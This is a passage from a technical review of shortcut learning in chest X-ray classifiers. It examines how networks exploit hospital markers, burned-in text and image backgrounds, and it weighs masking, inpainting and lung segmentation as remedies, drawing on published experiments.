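The marker swap in the main figure uses one pair of images, and the shoulder results come from two. The 1,000 random patches don't make up for this, because they come from the same images. The p-value measures how unusual the marker is among the patches of this pair, not how often a marker matters in other patients. The team audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the study as a whole was much larger than the swap test. Janizek warned in an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School that problems become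 clear only across many images. Swapping markers in several hundred randomly chosen pairs and reporting the distribution of changes, along with the new AUC, would show how much the classifier depends on markers overall.

A positive swap test proves that a marker can change this classifier's score in these images by more than a typical patch of the same size. The marker may still not decide the diagnosis, as the second row of the table shows, and the classifier may still use the lungs. A negative test proves less. In the last two rows, two markers had no special effect, which fits the saliency maps, but the classifier may respond to markers in other images. It may also recognise the source from the contrast or framing of the whole picture, which a swap barely alters.

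Some traces are harder to swap, such as a chest drain, which runs across the anatomy. An alternative is to compare patients with and without the trace, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did with drains. For their study, two students labelled CheXpert radiographs by hand until they had 300 images of collapsed lungs with drains. Comparing groups avoids artificial edges, but the groups may also differ in how ill the patients are.

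### Planting a marker at a known rate

Nobody knows in advance whether a classifier has learned a real marker. Researchers can instead add an artificial marker to the training images, choose how closely it correlates with the disease, and then test the classifier with the marker absent or on the wrong patients' images.

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) gave each of five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, its own symbol and trained networks on MIMIC-CXR. Each training image had a 90% chance of receiving symbols. Images that received them had a 90% chance of getting the symbols for the findings the patient had, and otherwise got the symbols for the findings the patient did not have. A finding's symbol therefore appeared on 81% of training images with the finding and 9% of those without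 it.

The test set was 234 CheXpert images labelled by three radiologists. For each finding, Palepu and Beam made one copy of the set with the symbol on all the positive images and another with the symbol on all the negative ones. These are the AUCs, averaged over the five findings:

| Network | No symbols | Symbol on positives | Symbol on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
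| Convolutional, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after further training on clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image–text, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after further training on clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The second row shows why removing a marker is not enough to test whether a network depends on it. On images without symbols, the network trained with symbols was as accurate as the one trained without them. But when the symbols were on the wrong patients, the network trained with symbols ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. It had presumably learned to classify images by the lungs from the 10% of training images without symbols, and to rely on the symbol whenever there was one.

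Removing a marker exposes some shortcuts. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on everyday photographs in which a white square in the corner marked the car class. The network's accuracy collapsed when the square was missing. A careful test therefore includes both removal and reversal.

Further training on clean images hardly helped the convolutional network. Palepu and Beam trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 1% of the CheXpert training images, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate, and its AUC on the reversed set rose only from 0.001 to 0.012. This makes sense because the symbol never appeared in the new images, so it could not cause errors for training to correct. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased classifier on its own unmarked images may leave the old shortcut intact.

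The image–text network recovered more. Palepu and Beam trained it with CLIP, which matches each image to its radiology report instead of to a list of labels. They expected it to learn less about the symbols because the reports do not mention them. Before further training, however, it ranked most pairs in the reversed set wrongly (0.165), and it was less accurate than the convolutional network on ordinary images. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols probably followed the findings more closely than real markers do, so the experiment shows how strongly a network can depend on a marker but does not measure that dependence in classifiers trained on real hospital data.

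A planted marker can affect more than one diagnosis. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that also produces a picture of what it has learned about each disease. Its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert images of enlarged hearts, and the text appeared clearly in the picture for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs (oedema), though they had not planted it as a sign of that condition. The two conditions often occur together, so a marker for one also predicts the other. Someone testing for hospital tokens would do well to check every disease the classifier predicts.

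### Whether saliency maps reveal the marker

Planted markers also let researchers check saliency maps against a known answer. Without one, a map that misses a lesion is hard to interpret. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared maps with outlines of collapsed lungs and boxes around pneumonia. It also examined how the maps changed as researchers randomised the network's weights, and whether the maps stayed similar after retraining. DeGrave and colleagues cite it as evidence that such maps fail to locate disease, but note that a map may miss a lesion either because it fails to show what the network used or because the network did not use the lesion. They favour the second explanation, and their results for markers that the maps had and had not highlighted support it, though only in two pairs of images.

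In the textbook experiment, the researchers knew that the network used the white square, and the maps usually highlighted it. They compared a pixel-level saliency map with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the filters of a late layer. When the square was present, the saliency map peaked on it in 96% of images and Grad-CAM in 100%. When the square was absent, they still peaked in the same corner in 56% and 92% of images, respectively. The maps of a network trained without the square rarely peaked there.

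The textbook's conclusion that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy method when the marker isn't visible holds if the marker was always in one place and the person reading the map knows where. Real markers vary in position, and a radiologist who sees a bright spot over an empty corner has no way to know what the network had learned to detect there.

Palepu and Beam made attribution maps of chest X-rays using a method related to Expected Gradients. The convolutional network trained with symbols appeared to use only the symbols when they were present. This agrees with its AUC of 0.001 on the reversed set, but the marker was unusually dominant, so this was an easy test of the maps.

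Averaging saliency maps over many images can reveal a weaker pattern. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) added a yellow marker to the top right corner of training images with stop signs, then averaged the maps for a network trained on them to find objects in photographs. The average map for stop signs showed a spot in that corner. In individual images, moving the marker sometimes made the network miss a sign or report one that wasn't there, but the network detected at least one stop sign without relying on the marker. A map of a single image can therefore overstate or understate how much the network relies on the marker in general.

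Maps also reveal only shortcuts that have a location. If a classifier recognises a hospital by noise or contrast across the whole image, the map may highlight the lungs, because the noise is there too. A reader would then mistake this for evidence that the classifier uses signs of disease. Maps are useful for choosing what to edit, but the evidence comes from whether the edit changes the classifier's output.

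### Covering the lungs or adding disease to them

One can also hide the disease instead of changing the marker, and see whether the classifier still detects it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs and used networks to classify what was left. They also asked a radiology resident to interpret the masked chest images. The comparison is useful because some signs of disease may remain visible outside the mask, and a network that uses them isn't taking a shortcut.

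Haynes used an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image, to measure how much COVID-19 classifiers depended on areas outside the lungs. The usual method of pretraining on everyday photographs and then training on a small COVID-19 dataset encouraged shortcuts. Classifiers pretrained on other chest X-rays depended less on areas outside the lungs and lost significantly less accuracy on new datasets.

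Newer tools add disease to a healthy image. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR to change a real radiograph to match a text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". If the classifier's score for an unrelated finding rises as well, the classifier may be treating one disease as a sign of another.

A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each judged 400 edited images. They considered 93% of the 800 realistic. For six of the requested findings, they saw the finding in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70% of cases. They acknowledge that the realism figure may be too high because the reader study included no unedited images.

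Four existing classifiers then scored seven images per patient: a normal original and six versions with one added finding each. All four raised their scores for findings that nobody had requested. For example, adding a lung mass raised the scores that one large model, Ark+, gave to all findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Part of this rise may be correct, because an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, compared with 35% to 50% of those with most other prompts. The generator may also make changes that people can't see, and it might even add traits of the single Boston hospital whose data it learned from. One possible control, similar to the random patches in a swap test, is to run the editor with a prompt that adds nothing and measure how much the scores change.

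The RoentMod team also trained a new classifier on real NIH images together with edited versions. Its AUC was higher than that of a classifier trained on the real images alone, by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% in external tests for five of six findings. But because each edited image had only one added finding, the new classifier tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. The same editor made the edited images for both training and testing, so the external gains on real images are more convincing than better results on edited images. None of these experiments tested hospital tokens directly, though an editor that can insert a mass could in principle insert a marker.

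Researchers can also use an image generator to find possible shortcuts they hadn't thought to test. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), researchers generated images to explain a network's diagnoses and looked for things that appeared along with the disease, such as catheters. Three radiologists then checked how often these appeared in the real radiographs.

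### Looking for shortcuts inside MedCLIP

All the tests so far change the image and watch the output. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network instead. MedCLIP is an image–text model trained on several chest X-ray collections. The researchers attached a small linear classifier, called a probe, to the output of each of the 16 blocks in its image network, and added one more at the end. They trained only these 17 probes to detect disease and left the network unchanged.

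For every block, they measured the probe's confidence, which is how far its predicted probability lies from 0.5. The idea comes from experiments by Boland and colleagues with planted shortcuts, where uniform noise across the image affected the early layers and a red square affected the later ones. Where confidence rises suddenly may therefore indicate whether a network is using something diffuse, like scanner noise, or local, like a drain or a marker.

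For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, the groups separated from block 13 onwards, which would fit a local shortcut such as a drain. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher in those with a drain. The final AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in earlier studies of other networks. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five images the researchers inspected had a drain despite a "no drain" label. Late layers normally respond to larger structures, including the collapsed lung itself, so a late rise in confidence is weak evidence of a shortcut.

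In the PadChest training images, enlarged hearts were about equally common on scanners from two manufacturers, Philips (9.3%) and Imaging Dynamics (IDC, 8.7%). Collapsed lungs were nearly eight times as common on Philips images (0.64%) as on IDC images (0.08%). If networks learn to rely on the scanner when disease rates differ between scanners, they should do so for collapsed lungs but not for enlarged hearts.

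The AUCs fit this prediction. For enlarged hearts, the overall AUC of 0.905 lies between those for the two scanners, 0.893 and 0.917. For collapsed lungs, the overall AUC of 0.875 is higher than either scanner's own, 0.801 for Philips and 0.852 for IDC. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled data from two hospitals. The test-set counts imply that the final probe correctly ordered about 95% of the pairs from different scanners, compared with 80% of the pairs within Philips. However, only 82 test images showed a collapsed lung, four of them from IDC scanners, so the pattern could be due to chance. The Philips patients may also have been sicker in general.

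The confidence curves for collapsed lungs in PadChest rise early, at block 3, as they would with scanner noise. But the IDC images also have an "R" in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their curves whether the network uses the noise or the letter. Covering the R and running the probes again would help separate the two.

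## Masking and inpainting text and laterality markers

If a classifier relies on markers, the obvious fix is to remove them from the images before training. Software has to find the markers, decide how much of the image to cover, and fill in the covered area. Each step can leave a trace, and if that trace is more common at one hospital than at another, the classifier can use it as a shortcut just as it used the marker.

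### Finding the writing

Many pipelines start with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters. In *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe using it on the Boston images. They converted each image to pure black and white at three thresholds, based on its brightest pixel, its darkest pixel, and a grey value that the machines often used for text. They then searched for text with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program. A single threshold would probably miss some text, because white letters over bright tissue vanish at settings that show them clearly on a black background.

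OCR programs are designed for words, but a laterality marker is often a single letter. In *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection*, Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025) lowered a threshold in the OCR program EasyOCR to avoid missing letters such as L and R. The alternative is an object detector, a network that learns from boxed examples to draw boxes around similar objects in new images. Truong and colleagues trained one, YOLOv11, to find lines of text, using images with artificial text in varied fonts, sizes and positions.

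Two other recent tools remove all text, whether or not it identifies the patient. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, free software developed and tested with radiographs from 39 centres in seven countries. In *From Redaction to Restoration*, Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) trained a text recogniser on photographs of words, many from street scenes, and applied it to medical images.

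| Tool | Test images | Text to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kline and colleagues | 29,876 of several types, artificial text | All | Recall 0.94, precision 0.85 |
| Selby and colleagues | Chest radiographs | All | Complete removal in 88.5% of images, partial in 2.3%, none in 0.4%; the rest had no text |
| Truong and colleagues | 1,000 of several types, artificial text | Patient identifiers | Recall 0.98, precision 0.99 |
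| Truong and colleagues | 200 with more crowded, realistic text | Patient identifiers | Recall 0.96, precision 0.88 |

The most relevant result here is from AutoQC, software that fully cleaned about 97% of the images that had any text. The figures from Truong and colleagues don't show how many markers their system would catch, because it treats markers as harmless text that can stay.

An average can also hide a serious failure. If the 3% of images that AutoQC did not fully clean were spread evenly over the hospitals, the leftover text would matter little, but if they all came from one hospital with an unusual font, that font would identify the hospital more reliably than before because the other hospitals' text would be gone.

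Covering fixed regions, usually the top corners, can remove writing without first detecting the text and markers, but only if all the writing is in those regions. Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, found that some markers were very close to the knee or even inside its outline.

### Choosing the area to cover

The simplest mask is a rectangle, but one that fits the text closely still reveals the text's length. The box over "AP PORTABLE" is longer than the box over "R", so a network may be able to recognise a bedside film even after the words are gone. A mask can instead follow the outline of the object, as in *A novel approach to remove foreign objects from chest X-ray images* (2020), which segments the object before filling the area.

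A mask that follows the outline of each letter carries a different risk, because it can miss the soft grey fringe that letters on a digital image usually have. *MedQA-MM* (2026) includes instructions for retrying when an image generator has not properly removed arrows, circles and other marks from a medical image. The instructions list arrowheads, edge pixels, dots and "faint ghost strokes" among the remnants to look for. A wider mask catches these but may cover anatomy.

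Masks can also cover the wrong part of an image. In 0.47% of images, AutoQC filled in part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. Kline and colleagues report a precision of 0.85, so about 15% of what their software masked was not text.

Masking must also come before any step that stretches the grey levels. A white label darkens the rest of a stretched image, and removing the label afterwards does not undo this, so the darkening still reveals that there was a label.

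### What each fill leaves behind

A black box has four straight edges and no texture, unlike anything in the body. Like the letters it covers, it stays visible when the image is shrunk. If the file stores the image as a negative, a program that writes zeros into it produces a white box instead.

Filling the masked area with the image's mean grey value makes the box less conspicuous over tissue, but it still stands out against the black background beside the body. The fill is also uniform, so it lacks the grain of a real radiograph.

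Random noise avoids the flatness. But if a program draws each pixel independently, the patch looks like static, unlike the rest of the radiograph, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shrinking the image from 3,000 to 224 pixels on each side also averages blocks of roughly 13 × 13 pixels. This reduces the spread of independent noise to about a thirteenth, so the patch is almost flat again by the time the network receives it.

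Classical inpainting extends the surrounding image into the hole. Kline and colleagues used the Telea algorithm, which fills the masked pixels in order of their distance from the mask's edge, nearest first. Each new value is a weighted average of the known or already filled pixels within a radius of three pixels. This averaging makes the patch too smooth. For example, the mean of ten independent noise values has about a third of their standard deviation. Fine structures that cross the hole, such as the edge of a rib, may also blur.

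Generative inpainting fills the masked area with new texture. Kline and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2, a general-purpose image generator, without retraining it on medical images. The model starts from noise and removes the noise step by step, using the rest of the image as a guide. The researchers then restored the original pixels outside the mask. The texture inside the mask comes from the generator rather than the X-ray detector, and it may not match the surrounding image at the border.

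They compared the fills with the original pixels, which they knew because they had added the text themselves. Telea had a slightly higher root-mean-square error than Stable Diffusion (28 against 25) but a much higher structural similarity (0.96 against 0.83), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Kline and colleagues caution that this score favours smooth fills even when they lose fine detail. Neither score measures whether a network could detect the patch. Training a network to distinguish filled images from untouched ones would test this more directly.

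A generator trained on chest radiographs should match the texture better, but it may erase signs of disease. *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (2018) trained its networks on 59,481 NIH images without recorded abnormalities, so that they would fill gaps with healthy-looking tissue. If the mask overlaps a lesion, the filled image shows healthy lung but is still labeled as diseased. The filled area may also have the style of the hospital that supplied the generator's training images.

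*Context Encoding Chest X-rays* (Belli, Sogancioglu and colleagues, 2018) reports that an expert could not tell its filled images from real ones half the time. However, the images were only 128 × 128 pixels, and human judgement is a weak guide to whether the filling worked, since networks can recognise a hospital from differences that people don't notice.

### How a mask becomes a new token

A network can still tell hospitals apart after text is masked if only one hospital's images have masks. Suppose, in the data of Zech and colleagues, that someone masks text on every Mount Sinai image and the NIH images have no text to mask. Ranking patients by whether their image has a masking box would then give the same AUC for pneumonia, 0.86, as ranking them by hospital.

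If every image has the same box in the same place, its presence provides no information: the share of images with a box is 100% among both diseased and healthy patients, and the AUC falls to 0.5. (The hospital may still be recognisable from the rest of the picture, and Dack and Dai found that it was after they put identical black patches in the top corners.)

The position of the box matters as well as its presence. *Data Augmentation using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia* (2020) shows images from COVIDx, a public compilation of COVID-19, pneumonia and other chest radiographs. The COVID-19 images have annotations at the top left, while the pneumonia images have an R on the left. Covering these marks in place would put a box on every image, but the box's position would still differ by disease.

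Quinsten and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a network to tell left knees from right ones. Radiographers put the right marker on one side of the image and the left marker on the other, so the network could have identified the knee from the position of a black rectangle covering the marker. They instead cropped each training image until no marker was visible. An alternative would be to mask the same areas in every image, covering every place where a marker appears in any of them, but this hides more anatomy as the number of hospitals grows.

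### Boxes in public datasets

Some datasets are already masked because their compilers had to remove names and dates. In MIMIC-CXR, black boxes cover only writing that might identify a patient, which Johnson and colleagues found using text patterns designed to err on the side of removal. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR and another dataset could therefore use the boxes to recognise images from MIMIC-CXR's Boston hospital. If only some of the hospital's machines print dates, the boxes may also reveal which machine took the image.

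In the original DICOM version, the file header records the coordinates of each black box. A researcher could use these coordinates to add boxes of the same sizes and positions to images from other sources, at the same rate for every source and disease label.

Other compilers removed more text. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) used an algorithm to remove all text from its chest radiographs, then checked by hand that none remained before the images left the hospitals. If those images were combined with MIMIC-CXR, any remaining text would show that an image came from Boston. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* found Tesseract too unreliable to use without checking. Its compilers looked through all the images and blacked out text on 97 of them, including radiographers' initials. They also found that the header field meant to report burned-in text was often wrong.

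Even manual checks can miss dates and times on chest X-rays, which *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* warns can be very hard to see. The summary describes a newer step at a COVID-19 image repository, in which software detects and reads the text and a person reviews the result. Comparable accounts for ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest are hard to find, so anyone combining these collections should first count the boxes and text in each one.

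### Pasting random markers into every image

Markers can also be made useless for prediction by replacing them at random. A program cuts markers out of images from all the training hospitals, then pastes a randomly chosen one into each image, regardless of hospital or disease. It also has to cover or remove the original marker, or the network can still use it for prediction.

Palepu and Beam's planted symbols help show why partial measures fail. Each symbol was on 81% of the images with a finding and 9% of those without it, so its presence multiplied the odds of the finding by 9. Adding the symbol to a random half of the images that lack it raises those rates to 90.5% and 54.5%, and its presence then multiplies the odds by only 1.7. But 9.5% of the images with the finding and 45.5% of those without it still have no symbol, so its absence divides the odds by 4.8, as it did before. The information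 disappears completely only when every image has the symbol.

Random markers have two advantages over masks. The program can replace one hospital's R with another's, so the image still shows the correct side. And because the network has learned to ignore markers, a new hospital doesn't need software to find them. However, a pasted letter may have visible edges, and it hasn't gone through the manufacturer's processing with the rest of the image, so a network might learn to ignore pasted letters and still react to real ones. No published study seems to have measured how well the method works on real hospital tokens.

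### Effects on accuracy

Few studies have measured how accuracy changes when only the markers and text are removed, and the recent ones did not test disease classifiers.

Selby and colleagues trained three networks to distinguish AP from PA frontal views, which burned-in text often labels. One was trained on the original images, one on images with the text inpainted and one on images with black boxes over the text. The network trained on the original images was significantly less accurate when tested on images with the text removed. The other two did well with either removal method. Removing text only when the classifier is in use can therefore reduce accuracy, because the network has learned to rely on that text.

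After inpainting, the activation maps overlapped least with the places where text had been, which suggests that this network relied least on those areas. The difference was statistically significant, though such maps are only indirect evidence.

Kline and colleagues tested whether inpainting affected a network that identifies the type of scan, such as CT or ultrasound. Its F1 score was 0.998 or 0.999 with every fill. The task is too easy to distinguish good fills from bad ones, and Kline and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for harder clinical tasks.

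*Equine radiograph classification using deep convolutional neural networks* (2022) tested a network that identified the body part, view and side in racehorse radiographs. The network was right about four-fifths as often on images with redacted text as on others. Redacted images made up 26.2% of the test set but only 21.9% of the correctly classified images. The redaction may not be the cause, since the redacted images may have come from particular machines or shown harder views.

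The closest evidence for disease classification comes from masking a much larger area. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that blacking out everything outside the lungs, in both training and testing, did not change the performance of networks trained on COVIDx. The paper attributes the remaining bias to contrast, noise and other overall differences rather than to symbols or text. Networks trained on unmasked images may still have used the markers, but networks trained without them performed equally well.

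### What doctors lose without the marker

Removing the marker also removes a safeguard against treating the wrong side. Quinsten and colleagues cite the case of a premature baby with a collapsed lung who died after doctors opened the chest on the wrong side. They were working from an image without a marker. Even before any masking, 1.3% of Quinsten and colleagues' training images had no marker and 0.38% had the wrong one, while 2.5% of the images from a neighbouring hospital had none.

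A lead marker also shows when an image has been flipped, because its letter is reversed along with the anatomy. Once software has painted over the marker, a mirrored chest film may go unnoticed. A doctor can't tell from the image alone whether the film is mirrored or the patient has situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement, because the heart appears on the right in both cases.

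For knees, a network can identify the side without a marker, because the fibula is always on the outer side of the leg. Quinsten and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 99.8% at their own hospital and a neighbouring one, and they expect similar networks to work for the chest. That seems right for most patients, but such a network would probably rely on the heart's position, which is misleading in the rare cases where the marker matters most.

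Some training methods deliberately discard the distinction between left and right. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, randomly mirrored their training images to add variety. This does little harm if the classifier only has to detect pneumonia, but it gives the network no basis for treating a heart on the right as abnormal.

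The file header cannot reliably replace the marker. Johnson and colleagues show an image from MIMIC-CXR whose header gives the wrong orientation. It is safer to mask only the copy that goes to the classifier and leave the original, with its marker, for the doctor.

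## Cropping and segmenting the lungs

Masking software has to find every marker. An alternative is to find the lungs and discard the rest of the image, which removes most tokens regardless of their font or position. This also removes the shoulders and the black border of the film, and it can remove signs of disease. Classifiers trained on lungs alone often score lower than those trained on full images, and researchers disagree about whether the lower score is a problem.

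### From radiograph to lung mask

A lung mask marks each pixel of an image as lung or not lung. Researchers usually produce it with a U-Net, a convolutional network in two halves. The first half shrinks the image step by step, so that each filter covers a wider area and can respond to something as large as a lung. The second half enlarges the result and outputs the probability that each pixel is lung. Connections between the halves carry over the fine detail needed to place the border accurately.

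A U-Net learns from radiographs on which somebody has already outlined the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, used 1,440 outlined images from public sources and 205 that they outlined themselves. They ran the network on their whole collection, redrew the masks it got wrong and repeated the process until they were satisfied. Each image then went through these steps:

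1. The U-Net takes the image at 400 × 400 pixels and outputs a mask.
2. An operation called opening shrinks the mask and grows it back by 5 pixels, which deletes small specks outside the lungs.
3. Dilation widens the mask by 5 pixels and smooths its border.
4. The program blacks out everything outside the mask, crops the image to the lungs and resizes it to 300 × 300 pixels.
5. A classifier trains on the resulting images.

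The usual score for a mask is the Dice coefficient,

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the set of pixels the software marked as lung and B the set that a person marked. It is 1 if the two masks are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If the person marked 100 pixels, the software 90, and 80 are in both, the Dice coefficient is 160/190, or 0.84.

Teixeira and colleagues reached a score of 0.982 on 83 test images. That score is high but still allows an error that matters to a doctor. A mask that lies entirely inside the true lung and misses 3.5% of it also scores 0.982, and the missing part could be the bottom corner, where fluid first collects.

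The score also depends on what the person drawing the reference masks counted as lung. The U-Net scored 0.991 on three collections but 0.979 on images from the GitHub COVID-19 collection. The reference masks for those images included the area where the lung and heart overlap, and the network's masks did not.

### Box crops and tight masks

A tight mask keeps only the lungs, while a box crop keeps everything in a rectangle around them, including the heart and most of the spine beside them. In *When does Bone Suppression and Lung Field Segmentation Improve Chest X-Ray Disease Classification?* (2018), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues drew the smallest box around the two largest lung regions and added a 100-pixel border on each side. A marker close to the shoulder may still fall inside such a box. Wires and pacemakers that lie over the lungs remain in the image with either method.

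Cropping also leaves more of the network's fixed-size input for the lungs, a benefit unrelated to shortcuts. On a radiograph 3,000 pixels wide, a mass 50 pixels wide shrinks to 8 when the image is resized to a width of 480. If the program first crops the image to a width of 2,400, the mass is 10 pixels wide after resizing. Blacking out the background without cropping doesn't have this benefit.

Baltruschat and colleagues tested box crops on images of 3,125 patients from the Indiana collection, which two radiologists had relabelled for the study. Cropping raised the AUC for masses from 0.764 to 0.821 and left the AUC for enlarged hearts at 0.95. The average over seven findings rose from 0.891 to 0.905. The team attributes the gain for masses to the higher resolution of the cropped images, and its radiologists had noticed many small masses. Because the training and test images came from the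 same collection, the experiment can't show whether cropping removes hospital shortcuts.

A region between the two extremes can keep nearly all visible disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) takes the outline that a rubber band would make around the lungs and heart, extends it below the lungs and widens it by 2.5% of the image size. On average, this region contained 99.0% of the area that radiologists marked on CheXpert images, 98.0% on VinDr-CXR images and 96.3% on NIH images. The study used the region to judge saliency maps rather than to train classifiers, but the figures suggest that software can discard the image corners and lose little visible disease.

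### COVID-19 classifiers with and without the background

Teixeira and colleagues trained their classifiers on 2,678 images from eight sources: 503 of COVID-19, 1,159 of other pneumonia and 1,016 of normal lungs. The GitHub collection supplied 418 of the COVID-19 images. The RSNA set supplied 2,000 of the others and none with COVID-19, so a network that recognised the source would nearly have the diagnosis. These are the F1 scores of three networks:

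| Network | COVID-19, full image | COVID-19, lungs only | Other pneumonia, full image | Other pneumonia, lungs only | Normal, full image | Normal, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The best F1 for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83, while the other two classes, which came mostly from the RSNA set, lost little. This would be expected if the networks had used the background to recognise an image's source, because the source separates COVID-19 from the other two classes but hardly separates those two from each other. However, the drop varies a lot between networks, and the test set had only 95 COVID-19 images.

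Activation maps averaged over the test images fit this interpretation. With full images, the maps often highlighted the top corners, where burned-in text usually is. With segmented images, they highlighted the lungs, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning because everything else was black.

The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish images from the GitHub collection, the RSNA set and all other sources. The best average F1 for the first two fell from 0.93 on full images to 0.78 on lungs alone. For RSNA images, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.91, but a program that always answered "RSNA" would score 0.84, because 386 of the 536 test images were from that set. The GitHub result is stronger evidence that the lungs alone can reveal an image's source. Its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.65, but always answering "GitHub" would give only 0.37.

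The disease itself may explain some of the remaining source recognition. Most GitHub images showed COVID-19 and no RSNA image did, so a network that detected COVID-19 in the lungs could use it to predict the source. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of the disease from that of other differences between the sources. A source classifier trained only on images with the same diagnosis would separate them.

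In a last experiment, they trained networks on segmented COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection and tested them on segmented COVID-19 images from two other sources, then swapped the two groups. The best average F1 was 0.74, and the AUC was 0.90. They conclude that the networks were identifying COVID-19 and not the source.

The design doesn't support that conclusion, because both groups took most of their negative images from the RSNA set (1,000 of 1,156 in the first and 1,000 of 1,019 in the second). A rule that scores every other image above every RSNA image would have an AUC of 0.93 on the first group and 0.99 on the second, by the formula for ranking patients by hospital alone. Teixeira and colleagues say that the shared source leaves some bias. They didn't repeat the experiment with full images, so the experiment also can't show whether segmentation helped.

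### A more honest classifier or lost evidence

A classifier's score can fall after masking because the mask removed a shortcut, some evidence of disease, or both. Testing the full-image and lung-only versions at another hospital helps distinguish these causes. Losing a shortcut that works only in the training data should lower the internal score but not the external one, while losing evidence of disease should lower both.

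*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* compares four COVIDx networks with and without the image background. Their positive and negative training images came from different sources, and they did as well internally without the background as with it. On Valencian images, masking raised average recall from 0.51 to 0.57 and precision from 0.59 to 0.62, where guessing would give a precision of 0.5. Masking therefore left the main shortcut in place. Recall rose by 0.16 in two of the networks and fell slightly in the other two.

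In one comparison from the same paper, lost evidence is the more likely explanation for the drop in performance. The networks were trained and tested only on Valencian images, so both classes came from the same regional databank and there were fewer source differences to use as a shortcut. Masking lowered average precision from 0.72 to 0.67 and recall from 0.65 to 0.64. The networks could still have used bedside films as a shortcut, so lost evidence may not explain all of this small drop.

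Other comparisons disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Enhancing the Generalizability of Deep Learning–Based Models for Lung Field Segmentation* (2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that was 97.4% accurate on full images and 95.4% accurate on segmented ones. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found no general improvement from training on lung regions. *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) claims that segmentation improves both accuracy and generalisation, but its classifiers used COVIDx, a dataset on which a good score may reflect where the images came from.

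Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined activation maps with medical experts and, based on these maps, argue in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* that segmentation is necessary for classifying COVID-19. Such maps can't establish that a network restricted to the lungs will be more accurate at another hospital.

Removing the lungs instead of the background shows how much the background can contribute to classification. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on each of five versions of COVIDx to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Each network's test images had the same kind of mask as its training images. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

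| Version of the images | Mean accuracy | Range over five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.921 | 0.910–0.933 |
| Lungs only | 0.903 | 0.887–0.920 |
| Box around the lungs only | 0.912 | 0.897–0.920 |
| Lungs blacked out | 0.905 | 0.873–0.927 |
| Box around the lungs blacked out | 0.863 | 0.817–0.897 |

On average, the networks performed as well on images with the lungs removed as on images showing only the lungs. An accuracy of 0.92 on full COVIDx images is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognize pneumonia. A drop of 0.02 after masking is also weak evidence that masking removed useful information.

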